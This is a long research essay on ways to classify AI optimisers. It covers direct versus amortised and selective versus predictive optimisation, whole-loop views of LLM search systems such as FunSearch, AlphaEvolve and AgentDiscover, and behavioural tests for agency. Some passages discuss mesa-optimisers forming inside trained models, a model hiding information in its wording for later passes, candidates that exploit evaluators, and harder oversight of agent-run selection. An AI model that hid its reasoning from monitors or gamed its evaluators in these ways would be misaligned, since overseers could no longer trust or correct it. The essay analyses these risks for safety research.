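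### What unlimited computation would do

Millidge's main safety argument is a thought experiment in which each kind of optimiser has unlimited computation. A direct optimiser would find and produce the answer that minimises f, even if it were unlike anything the system had produced before, so its behaviour could depart from its past behaviour by any amount. An amortised optimiser would arrive at the best possible model of its training data, so if that data records ordinary behaviour, it would predict ordinary behaviour.

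Millidge applied this to a proposal to solve AI alignment by asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The training data include no such textbook, but they do include people's guesses about what one might contain, so a better model would produce more realistic guesses. He concluded that the proposal could work only if the model generalised wrongly and happened to find the solution, and that this should become less likely as models improve.

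If he is right, developers can control an amortised optimiser partly by choosing the examples in its dataset, whereas with a direct optimiser everything depends on making the reward function safe. If dangerous behaviour is very unlikely according to the data, more computation should improve safety, and the main remaining risk is that the network makes such behaviour more likely than the data warrant. Millidge also expected amortised systems to follow scaling laws, the regular curves along which a model's error falls as data and computation increase. He therefore thought that developers could, at least in theory, characterise behaviour in new situations before deployment, and that sudden jumps in ability from little data were much less likely.

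A reader questioned whether scaling laws extend to new situations. The laws describe error on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the ways future data might differ. The CoinRun agent, a useful test of the argument, ignored the moved coin because it stayed very close to its past behaviour, as Millidge would predict.

Another reader replied that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". Given a dataset of a dangerously capable planner's actions, a network could learn to imitate the planner, and calling the result amortised wouldn't make it harmless. Someone else defended Millidge by pointing out that his distinction still rules out the textbook proposal. Both points seem right to me, though limited, because the safety benefit comes from the content of the data and learning a mapping only preserves it.

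A further objection is that Millidge's limit holds the dataset fixed while computation grows. In reinforcement learning, extra computation mostly goes into gathering more experience, so unlimited computation would also mean unlimited data. If exploration reached the unwanted solutions that a direct optimiser would have found, the data would include them, and the policy would learn to produce them if they earned high reward. The reader who raised this objection suspected that removing such solutions from the data would be as hard as keeping a direct optimiser away from them. The prediction that behaviour stays close to the data is therefore much less reassuring when the system generates its own data than when people have collected and checked them.

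Some systems don't fit either category as a whole. One reader asked about a system that solves a problem by writing a program. The system writes the program after the problem arises, as in direct optimisation, but it may not compare any solutions while writing. The finished program may itself carry out a search, or it may be a quick rule that people can reuse on thousands of similar problems, which amortises the effort of writing it. The timing view can still describe each stage separately.

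### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Millidge used his distinction to explain a disagreement about reward. Shard theory holds that reinforcement learning gives an agent many drives, each active in particular contexts, instead of a single goal. A related claim is that trained policies do not pursue reward. Older arguments about AI risk often assume something closer to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to Millidge, shard theory describes amortised agents and the older arguments describe direct ones.

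This view rests on the different roles reward plays in model-free training and in planning. In model-free training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if high reward followed it. Reward changes the weights, but the finished policy doesn't need to receive or calculate it, so developers could delete the reward function after training and the policy would still repeat and generalise the behaviour that earned reward. A planner needs its reward function to choose any action, and changing the function could change its next move. The iterative policy that Marino and colleagues trained behaved like a planner in this respect, since it followed a new value estimate as soon as they supplied one.

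This view suggests that tampering with the reward function after training would immediately change a planner's goals but not a trained policy's. The policy would also be harder to correct, because developers would have to retrain it.

Under this argument, a policy could still come to pursue reward, because a network could learn to represent reward, or something close to it, and plan how to get it. Deleting the external reward function wouldn't remove that internal goal. Shard theorists implicitly expect advanced AI to resemble model-free agents more than planners, and Millidge thought this quite likely because planning in open-ended environments is so difficult.

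### Direct optimisers inside amortised ones

For some problems, the best way to predict the answer may be to work it out. Training an amortised system could then produce a direct optimiser inside it, which is how Millidge understood the danger of mesa-optimisers. Developers would overestimate the safety of such a system and underestimate how well it generalises. A reader of DragonGod's summary asked how a direct optimiser differs from a mesa-optimiser. They differ mainly in origin, since programmers can also write a direct optimiser by hand.

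In a postscript, Millidge discussed the possibility that amortised training will produce models that do their own direct optimisation, and said he was uncertain about it. One reader thought this was the main worry and did not belong in a postscript. It is a serious difficulty for the timing view, because the view's predictions about amortised systems hold only if no direct optimiser has formed inside them, and checking that requires looking at the algorithm, as Hubinger and colleagues do.

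Millidge thought a powerful direct optimiser would be hard to form within a single pass through a network, because the pass has a fixed length and lacks the loops and branches that tree search uses. A reader answered that nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs. The parallel pathways that Lin and colleagues later found in a chess network give this reply some support. Millidge himself mentioned evidence that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, possibly by running something like gradient descent internally.

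Optimisation could also extend over several passes. A language model reads its own earlier output each time it produces a new token, so each pass can build on earlier ones. Millidge suggested that a mesa-optimiser might hide information in the wording of its output for later passes to use. He thought this would probably be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that scratch-pads and external memory are meant to carry information forward. He also regarded prompting a model to write out its steps as a basic way of getting it to plan, and reasoning models now write out long working before they answer. A system can therefore do direct optimisation over many passes even if each pass is amortised.

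### Selective and predictive optimisation

Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (12 May 2026) draws a similar distinction without reference to timing. Something that reliably achieves an outcome may do so because predictions guide its behaviour, or because a process such as evolution selected the behaviour for achieving that outcome. The predictions can be a designer's, so a bottle cap would count as a product of prediction. Douglas says the two often mix, and every predictive optimiser ultimately came from a selective one.

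The first two columns below give six of Douglas's examples, and the third applies Millidge's question to them.

| Example | Douglas's category | When the optimisation takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic | Selective | Mostly after the antibiotic arrives |
| Gradient descent on Atari games | Selective | Before the finished policy plays |
| Tree search in Connect Four | Predictive | During each move |
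| People genetically modifying crops | Predictive | Before anyone plants the crop |
| AlphaZero training a policy on its own simulated games | Mixed | During self-play, with the results stored in the policy |
| People breeding dogs | Mixed | Before each dog is born |

The Atari and Connect Four examples fit both distinctions neatly, but the bacteria and the crops don't. Bacteria solve a new problem after it arises, without predicting anything. A modified crop depends on its designers' predictions, yet it can't respond to a pest they never considered. Douglas's prediction of good generalisation applies to the designers, not the crop. To forecast how a system will handle a new situation, we therefore need to know both whether prediction shaped the system and whether anything is still making predictions when the situation arises.

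*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* distinguishes selection from planning by how each evaluates behaviour. Selection by an outer process such as evolution uses the actual consequences, whereas a planner models the consequences of several possible actions and compares them. Selection therefore can't go wrong through a mistaken model of the world, but it has no information about situations that haven't occurred. One reader of Douglas's essay went further and called selection a special case of prediction, in which the future is predicted to be exactly like the past. On this account, selected behaviour generalises poorly because that prediction fails when the environment changes.

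Douglas also warns that people who overlook selection may underestimate how much computation went into a system. A policy that answers in a few milliseconds can take years of computer time to produce, as the chess networks trained on Stockfish's labels did. Using little computation at run time therefore doesn't show that a system has put little pressure on a flawed objective.

Several readers disagreed about whether gradient descent belongs in the selective category. Natural selection removes some members of a varied population, whereas gradient descent works on a single network. The reader who raised this difference also cited research in which language models trained by evolutionary methods behaved differently from those trained by gradient descent. Another replied that both processes make local changes with little or no foresight, and that gradient descent can be viewed as choosing among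 all the small steps available from the current weights. A third suggested that it selects among circuits already present in the random starting network, but someone else said this was false.

Gradient descent can arguably also be called predictive in a very limited sense, since it uses the slope of the loss to estimate what a small change in the weights will do. But it doesn't predict the situations in which people will later use the network. Douglas's prediction of poor generalisation requires this lack of foresight, which holds whether or not gradient descent counts as selection. The category is less useful for predicting how networks trained by evolution will differ from those trained by gradient descent, because it includes both.

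## The view that the whole loop is the optimiser

The timing view classifies each stage of a program-writing system separately. A third view treats the stages together as one optimiser. In FunSearch, the optimiser would be the combination of the language model, the outer loop, the evaluator and the database of past programs, not any one of them alone.

### The case for one unit

The main argument is that a scaffolded system can get much better at reaching its objective while the model inside it stays the same. In *optimize anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues started with a 10-line program that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Their optimisation loop rewrote the program until it had more than 300 lines, and its score rose from 32.5% to 89.5%. A classification based only on the model would be the same before and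 after.

In a survey, Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) make a related point by calling a scaffolded language model semi-parametric, because its behaviour depends both on the model's weights and on prompts, tools and code that developers or another model can improve by rewriting. Their definition of a scaffold requires the model to use tools, so it excludes best-of-n. The whole-loop view can include best-of-n, since it is a simple outer loop.

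FunSearch also gives the argument some support. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a more capable one because they needed many samples, and they found that the exact choice of model mattered little as long as the model had trained on enough code.

If the view is right, changes outside the model can affect all three safety properties. Over-optimisation should get worse as the loop scores more candidates, even if nobody retrains the model. Skill in a new setting should depend on how well the loop and the model work together there. A goal stored in a prompt or memory could change without training.

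### Five decisions in one cycle

Let H_t be the system's memory at the start of cycle t, θ the model's weights and S the evaluator. Each cycle involves five decisions:

1. What to show the model: the system builds a context c_t from H_t, for example the task description and the best program so far.
2. What to propose: the model draws N candidates x₁, …, x_N from p_θ(x | c_t), the probabilities it assigns to different texts after reading c_t.
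3. How to score: the evaluator computes S(x_i) for each candidate.
4. What to remember: the system adds candidates and scores to its memory, and may delete others, which gives H_(t+1).
5. When to stop: if the budget has run out, the system returns an answer, usually the candidate with the highest score. Otherwise it begins cycle t + 1.

The simplest strategy tested in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) always shows the model the best program so far. Suppose the memory holds five programs, with scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.91. The model receives the one that scored 0.91 and writes 16 variations on it. If the best variation scores 0.93, the next cycle starts from that one. After 100 cycles the system has tested 1,600 candidates and stops.

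Changing one decision gives a different strategy. Suppose that in 20% of cycles the system instead shows the model a program drawn at random from its whole memory. The best of the five programs then has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 of being shown, and each of the others 0.04. The search occasionally returns to a program that scores lower but may have more room for improvement.

### Changing the loop, and changing the model

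Gupta and colleagues compared 30 fixed strategies, giving each the same number of candidates. They tested four models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on three mathematical problems, for a total of 12 model-problem pairs and more than 3.1 million candidates. Many of the strategies were intermediate steps between the simple strategy and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. For each strategy, they compared the best of five runs with the best of five runs of the simple strategy, and repeated the comparison with many random draws from a pool of such runs.

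The strategy with 20% random choice did best, beating the simple strategy on at least seven of the 12 pairs in 91% of comparisons. But among 30 strategies, one or two are likely to look good by luck, and after Gupta and colleagues corrected for this, the result was not significant (p = 0.68). The full OpenEvolve strategy came last, beating the simple one on most pairs in only 3% of comparisons. With five runs per strategy, the study could have missed a modest advantage, and larger models might respond differently.

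Changing strategy during the run did help. The best schedule started 12 runs with various strategies, then kept the leading five after a quarter of a run, the leading two after half and the leading one after three quarters. This uses (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5 full runs of computation. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the simple strategy. Five runs with assorted strategies averaged 84.54% when none were dropped, so most of the small gain came from using early scores to decide which runs to continue.

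These results are a problem for classifying systems by the design of their loops. Random exploration helped some combinations of model and problem and hurt others, so we can predict little from a strategy's name without knowing the rest of the system.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, did the reverse by testing 15 models in one fixed loop. They gave each model eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and finding equations that fit data, and collected 72,000 candidate solutions. Models that gave better answers without the loop usually finished higher, but some that started with nearly equal scores finished with very different ones. On a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral-7B began about level. Gemini kept finding shorter routes, while Mistral kept producing unusual ones that were no shorter.

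Zhang and colleagues found that how often a run beat its own record explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's ability without the loop did. This is not very surprising, because a run that often beats its record will tend to finish high. They also found, more informatively, that models that proposed more unusual candidates did no better, and that the successful models mostly made small improvements close to solutions that already scored well. The models are now old, so the ranking is out of date, but the study shows that a test of single answers can miss how well a model will work inside a loop.

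### Who makes each decision

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed outer loop selects past programs and a model only proposes new ones. Two systems from 2026 give much more of the work to an agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ReASearch, and *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the system of the same name.

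| Decision | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | ReASearch | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to show the model | Outer loop picks two programs | Outer loop picks a program to improve and other strong ones | Outer loop adds a summary every turn, and the agent looks up the rest | Agent queries a database after reading a short summary |
| What to propose | Model writes a function | Two models write edits | Agent plans changes, and a separate model call writes the code | Agent writes candidates after its own experiments |
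| How to score | User's program | User's program, with cheap tests first | Supplied evaluator, used when the agent chooses | Supplied evaluator on a separate server, used when the agent submits |
| What to remember | Outer loop keeps valid programs and clears out weak populations | Outer loop keeps programs for score and variety | Outer loop logs experiments, and the agent writes down lessons | Server records every candidate, and the agent records ideas and lessons |
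| When to stop | People decide | People set a computing budget | Agent decides how to spend a fixed budget | Agent ends each session, within a budget that people set |

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended FunSearch's method from single functions to much larger programs. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the fast model Gemini Flash supplies many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies better ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes the rest of the design. The user marks the part of a program that the models may edit. The database keeps the best programs of many different kinds, in several separate populations, so that one successful approach doesn't crowd out the others. The evaluator discards weak candidates with a test that needs little computing before it runs one that needs more, and evaluating a single candidate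 can take around 100 hours of computing. AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems.

Some systems fall in between. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent improves programs and can consult the whole database while it works. A second agent rejects candidates that exploit the evaluator, but a fixed rule still determines which program the first agent starts from.

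### Giving the search to an agent

Li and colleagues investigated how much of a search an agent could run without a fixed selection rule. Their agent has tools to run the evaluator, edit code, analyse results in Python and save lessons. In one set of experiments, the agent improved the instructions given to a second model, the "student".

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the student model, GPT-5, solved 35.6% with its original instructions. GEPA, a prompt optimiser with a fixed selection rule, raised this to 42.2%, and ReASearch raised it to 53.3%. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the optimising model and made the same number of calls to the student. ReASearch's advantage over GEPA was much smaller on other tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, where ReASearch reached 52.0% and GEPA 50.7%.

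In one Terminal-Bench run, the agent's third prompt scored 63.6% on the validation tasks, which are separate from the final test. The agent then made three changes at once, and the score fell by three points. It traced the fall to a search command that had become too narrow and missed files. The outer loop's code had no rule for when to backtrack, so the agent itself decided to return to the third prompt. It added one sentence about formatting, and the score rose to 71.2%.

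The agent also doesn't have to submit the candidate with the highest score. On AIME it combined parts of earlier prompts into a new one and submitted that without validating it. The new prompt scored 52.0% on the final test, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. Explicit search chooses the highest-scoring candidate, whereas this agent used the scores as evidence in deciding what to submit.

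AgentDiscover goes further in this direction. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested it on 24 problems: seven programming contests from the Japanese site AtCoder, six mathematical optimisation tasks, five computer systems tasks, two mathematical inequalities, two programs for graphics chips, one biology task, and a programming test from Anthropic. AgentDiscover's programs would have won all seven contests. OpenEvolve's programs, produced with the same model and budget on five of those contests, would have finished between 1st and 37th.

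The clearest cost comparison comes from Anthropic's test, in which systems try to write a program that runs in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. After $25 of model use, AgentDiscover had a program that took 1,016 cycles. EvoX, the best of four rival systems, was still at 1,098 after $118, by which time AgentDiscover had reached 960. In a second run, AgentDiscover reached 1,010 cycles and EvoX reached 1,139. In one AtCoder contest, AgentDiscover matched the original winner after spending $22.34, while its closest rival needed $72.97.

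Putting an agent in charge may only partly explain these results. The agent can experiment before it submits anything, while a model in a fixed loop has to produce each candidate in one attempt. CORAL, a rival system in which an agent also runs the search, did worse on Anthropic's test than EvoX, whose outer loop is programmed and replaces the selection rule only when progress stalls. How a system manages its agent's memory also seems to matter.

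### What the agent sees and remembers

Li and colleagues describe ReASearch as having no fixed outer-loop search procedure, but one of their experiments shows that its outer loop still contributes substantially to its performance. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on improving machine-learning programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and equivalent instructions for both. The two tied on training a small language model, but ReASearch reached 84.0% on image classification, compared with 78.6% for Claude Code, and scored 4,500 on the Atari game Q*bert, compared with 1,250.

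The researchers attribute the gap to the information the outer loop adds to the agent's prompt. On every turn it adds the best result so far, the last 20 experiments and the saved lessons, and after three experiments without progress it also adds a warning. Claude Code could save this kind of information and look it up later, but an agent that is stuck may never look. The gap is good evidence for the whole-loop view because the model and the instructions were matched.

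ReASearch's memory was also useful on Terminal-Bench. Without it the score fell from 53.3% to 48.1%, which was still above GEPA's.

AgentDiscover keeps its history in a graph database of ideas, candidates, work sessions and lessons. Links between these items record which ideas a candidate used and which earlier candidates it came from. The agent can look up the best candidate for each idea, or trace the leading candidates back to a common ancestor. Its most frequent query returns the number of times the search has tried each idea and the best score for each. UCB1 uses much the same information, but the agent decides for itself how to weigh it.

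To test the database, Farahbakhsh and colleagues replayed eight sessions with the same history stored in plain files. Before submitting its first candidate, an agent with the database made 28 model calls on average, costing $4.10. An agent with the files made 1.4 times as many calls and read 1.3 times as much text.

AgentDiscover also resets its context. Each model call processes the entire session again, so calls become more expensive as the session goes on, and the agent may get stuck on its earlier reasoning. When the agent detects that it has stalled, or that continuing would cost more than starting afresh, it writes down a lesson and ends the session. A new agent then starts with an empty context but the same database and tools.

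When the search had gone more than five candidates without progress, a reset raised the chance of a new record and the size of the improvement. In one run on a data-transfer problem, every improvement came right after a reset. Since the agents chose when to reset, the stalls that ended in a reset may have differed from the others.

A better-controlled experiment tested a second agent, which reads the records of past sessions and writes advice for later ones. The researchers copied a run at 15 points and added advice to each copy. With advice, the next agent beat the previous best result within two candidates in 73% of cases, compared with 33% without it. Two rounds later, the advised copy was ahead in ten cases, level in two and behind in three.

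### Updating the weights during a run

In all four systems in the table, the model's weights stay fixed while the search runs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that learns during the search. It draws a group of candidates from the same starting point, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write candidates like the better ones. If R_i is a candidate's score, R̄ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the strength of the update is approximately

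(R_i − R̄)/σ

This formula causes trouble late in a search. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give updates of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 give the same updates, although differences that small may be noise.

*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division by σ early in the search, so small differences produce small updates. Later it rewards candidates for how much they improve the best result in a group. It also splits the work between a smaller "advisor" model, whose weights change during the run, and a stronger model with fixed weights. The advisor chooses which idea to try, and the stronger model writes the code. If one model did both jobs, a good idea could get a low score because of a bug, and the model would learn to avoid that idea. On load balancing, product recommendation and protein design, the system did better than a leading evolutionary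 system without such training.

Learning of this kind can use a lot of resources. According to Yan and colleagues, earlier methods often generated 512 candidates for each update, so one update could use more resources than an entire run of an efficient system with fixed weights. AgentDiscover also beat TTT-Discover, which updates weights during its search, on every task where their results could be compared. But AgentDiscover used much newer models, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether updating weights is worthwhile.

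Systems that update their weights while working on a problem don't fit the usual division between training and use. The updates look like training, but they are made in response to the problem and to help solve it, so by Millidge's definition they are part of direct optimisation. If the developers later use the updated model on other problems, the same updates also count as amortised optimisation. An observer couldn't tell from the run alone whether that will happen.

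### How the two earlier views classify these systems

On the timing view, FunSearch is a hybrid like AlphaGo, because its outer loop optimises directly using amortised proposals from the model. Better proposals should reduce the amount of search needed. Akhbari notes that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, although AlphaEvolve differs in other ways too.

Memory allows some amortisation outside the weights. Li and colleagues gave a new ReASearch run the lessons file from an earlier run on the same task, which was to reduce a small language model's prediction error. The new run started at an error of 0.977 instead of 0.998, so the file had carried over some of the earlier run's work. The earlier run had finished at 0.969. Millidge's formula for amortised optimisation has a term for the network's weights but none for memory, so it doesn't cover this case.

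In Demski's terms, FunSearch's outer loop performs selection, because it can discard a bad program, while the model inside it performs control, because it can't take back a token once it has written it.

AgentDiscover adds another layer of control around the selection. The agent follows a single path through its session, and its early reasoning affects everything it does later. A context reset removes that influence. This undoes part of the path, which a control process normally can't do, but it doesn't recover money the agent has spent on poor ideas.

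When the model takes over more of a system's decisions, the model's label changes, but the system's can stay the same. FunSearch and AgentDiscover both generate and score candidates, so both are explicit search when taken as a whole. Replacing the model in FunSearch with a stronger one improves the proposals and leaves the selection rule unchanged. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that in AgentDiscover a stronger model also changes the search, because the agent decides which candidates to revisit and which ideas to drop. Without the agent, AgentDiscover would still have a database and an evaluator but nothing to choose what to try next, so it would be misleading to call its model a mere source of proposals.

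Selection is easier to oversee in FunSearch than in AgentDiscover, because developers can read FunSearch's selection rule in its code and change it. AgentDiscover's agents wrote more than 2,500 database queries and used different rules at different times, so developers would have to work out from the records how a particular run made its selections.

### Coordinates instead of classes

Akhbari's vocabulary, published in July 2026, describes an automated research system by eight parts instead of assigning it to a class. A designer can vary each part separately. The table below gives Akhbari's description of AlphaEvolve and applies the same scheme to AgentDiscover, which appeared three months later.

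| Part | AlphaEvolve | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Two kinds of Gemini model | A series of coding agents, each with a fresh context |
| Operations | Edits to marked code | Queries, experiments, new tools and submissions |
| Communication | No direct messages | No direct messages between sessions |
| Permissions | Either model may make any edit | The agent can read the whole database but can write only through tools that check its input |
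| Shared state | Program database | Graph database, tools and written advice |
| Control policy | A fixed rule samples programs | The agent chooses what to do and when to end a session |
| Starting conditions | User's program and prompt template | Task description and summary of the database |
| Evaluator | User's program, run in stages | The task's program, run on a separate server |

The evaluator is on the list because a system's reported gains depend on how closely its score tracks real quality. Akhbari uses this to divide the common complaint that research systems lack taste into two faults. A system that rarely proposes anything new needs changes to its agents or their starting conditions, while one that proposes good ideas but scores them badly needs a better evaluator.

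The scheme is most useful for checking how many parts differ between the systems being compared. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues replaced the graph database with files, they changed little besides the shared state, so the difference in cost is easy to interpret. AgentDiscover and OpenEvolve, by contrast, differ in nearly every row of the table.

Akhbari applied the vocabulary to ten systems and found that only a few parts of each reflected deliberate choices. Akhbari calls this coding a descriptive map rather than a validated measurement. The vocabulary lists nine ways in which a system can change its own structure during a run, such as adding an agent or withdrawing a permission, but none of them updates a model's weights. One could record a weight update as replacing one agent with another, but that would hide how PACEvolve++ works.

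Listing a system's parts also doesn't predict anything by itself, and the parts can interact. Gupta and colleagues found that the same exploration rule helped one model and hurt another. Even so, a prediction about a single part, such as the number of candidates scored, is easier to test than one about "scaffolded systems" in general.

### Where to draw the boundary

One objection to the whole-loop view is that it draws the optimiser's boundary arbitrarily, because selection also happens outside the loop. Training selected the model's weights before the loop began, people chose the evaluator and the starting program, and users decide which results to keep.

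Experiments show that people's choices in setting up the loop can greatly affect its results. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve programs for two prediction contests. They supplied the starting program either as one function or as several. On the first contest, the best of five runs beat 87% of human entries when it started from several functions and 73% when it started from one. Average accuracy on that contest was almost identical for the two versions, so luck may explain part of the gap. On the second contest, the single function did better, beating 76% of entries compared with 55% for several functions.

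People also did some of the searching in FunSearch. For some problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several experiments and reported the best result, which is best-of-n with researchers as the outer loop. They also read one of the programs FunSearch had found, noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically, and used that symmetry to build larger sets than before.

The best reply is that the boundary depends on the question. If a developer wants to know what a system will do when it runs overnight with a particular evaluator, the optimiser should include everything that affects which candidates survive during the run. Anything settled beforehand is a starting condition. Under this rule, the optimiser includes FunSearch's database and evaluator but not the training of its model. It also includes the weight updates in PACEvolve++, because they happen during the run, and would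 include a person who checked the results every hour and chose which candidates to develop.

Under the rule, the optimiser includes more when the period is longer. Over a year, users will drop some tools and keep others, lessons files will pass from one run to the next, and developers will retrain the model on records of its successes. Someone asking what the system will be like by then has to count all of these as part of the optimiser. That makes prediction much harder, because developers can't replay a year of other people's choices the way they can replay a night's run with one component changed.

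## The view that behaviour classifies better than mechanism

The fourth view classifies a system by what it reliably brings about, whatever is inside it. To apply any of the earlier views, an observer has to inspect a network's weights, its training history or the program around it. Outsiders often can't see these, and even the engineers who trained a network can rarely work out its algorithm from the weights.

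Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour, as with the two programs that play identical chess although only one searches. Demski later argued that two systems equally effective at reaching a bad outcome are equally concerning, which supports classifying systems by behaviour. His suggestion that selection and control are ways of analysing an object also supports this.

The view has a precursor in the philosophy of Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's construction, as when predicting a planet's orbit. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as people do with animals. Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified whenever it helps with prediction.

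### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer can describe any system either as a device, using a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, using a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The calculation compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each description.

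Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and M_g their probability averaged over all the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule specifies an action for every combination of the last move and the kind of cell in front, so there are more than 10^14 possible rules, but only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both descriptions allow the triangle to depart occasionally from the rule or the best action.

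In one case the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps. The probability of this path is about 1.5 × 10^−8 if the triangle is a device (M_d) and about 5.3 × 10^−17 if it is an agent (M_g). Both are tiny because any particular path is improbable in advance, but M_d is nearly 300 million times larger, so the triangle is almost certainly a device. In another case the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. M_d is then about 1.3 × 10^−8 and M_g about 1.2 × 10^−5, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.999.

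The table gives these probabilities as negative natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
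| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Whether the triangle that changes direction looks like an agent depends on the observer's assumptions. Its agent score is 30.30 under a model in which goals can change partway through. If the goal has to stay fixed, the score is 92.14, and the same movements look like a device's. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

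They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without tree search. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. They therefore see it as a strong case for the intentional stance, although Hubinger and colleagues would first want to know whether it searches internally. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

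### Whether the system would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in this method. First, the description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so it can classify a system as goal-directed when its success is luck. For example, a rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for stopping the water.

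"Discovering Agents" proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

One example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depends on the consequences.

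Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm from such experiments and proved that it identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to the changes, but real systems often don't. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency".

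Whether a trained policy counts as an agent depends on whether the observer includes its training process. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that a player won by being checkmated. AlphaZero's finished policy network would keep playing ordinary chess because its weights no longer change, so it isn't an agent on its own. The network and its training process together are an agent, since self-play under the new rules would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in the same way, and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. If heaters cooled rooms, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently.

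Tree search with random play-outs would pass without training, because it would choose different moves as soon as someone gave it the new rules. In these cases the test separates systems much as Millidge's distinction does, without anyone having to look inside them. A language model is harder to place because it can change its plan when a prompt describes a new rule, even when its weights are fixed, so it may pass for some changes and fail for others.

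The test can reveal influence that designers didn't intend. Earlier researchers had proposed that a system recommending online content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to the content, the predictions and recommendations would change too. Under the paper's definition, the system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

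The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents: the actor, which aims to follow the critic's predictions, and the critic, which aims to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, so classifying by behaviour still requires deciding where to draw a system's boundary.

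### Ends of a spectrum

A milder position keeps the categories but treats them as ends of a spectrum. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* does this for the timing of optimisation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do it for behaviour, by measuring how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices from a goal. The observer considers goal-seekers at every level of competence and uses whichever predicts best. For one choice among k actions, the score is

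the average of log q(a) − log(1/k)

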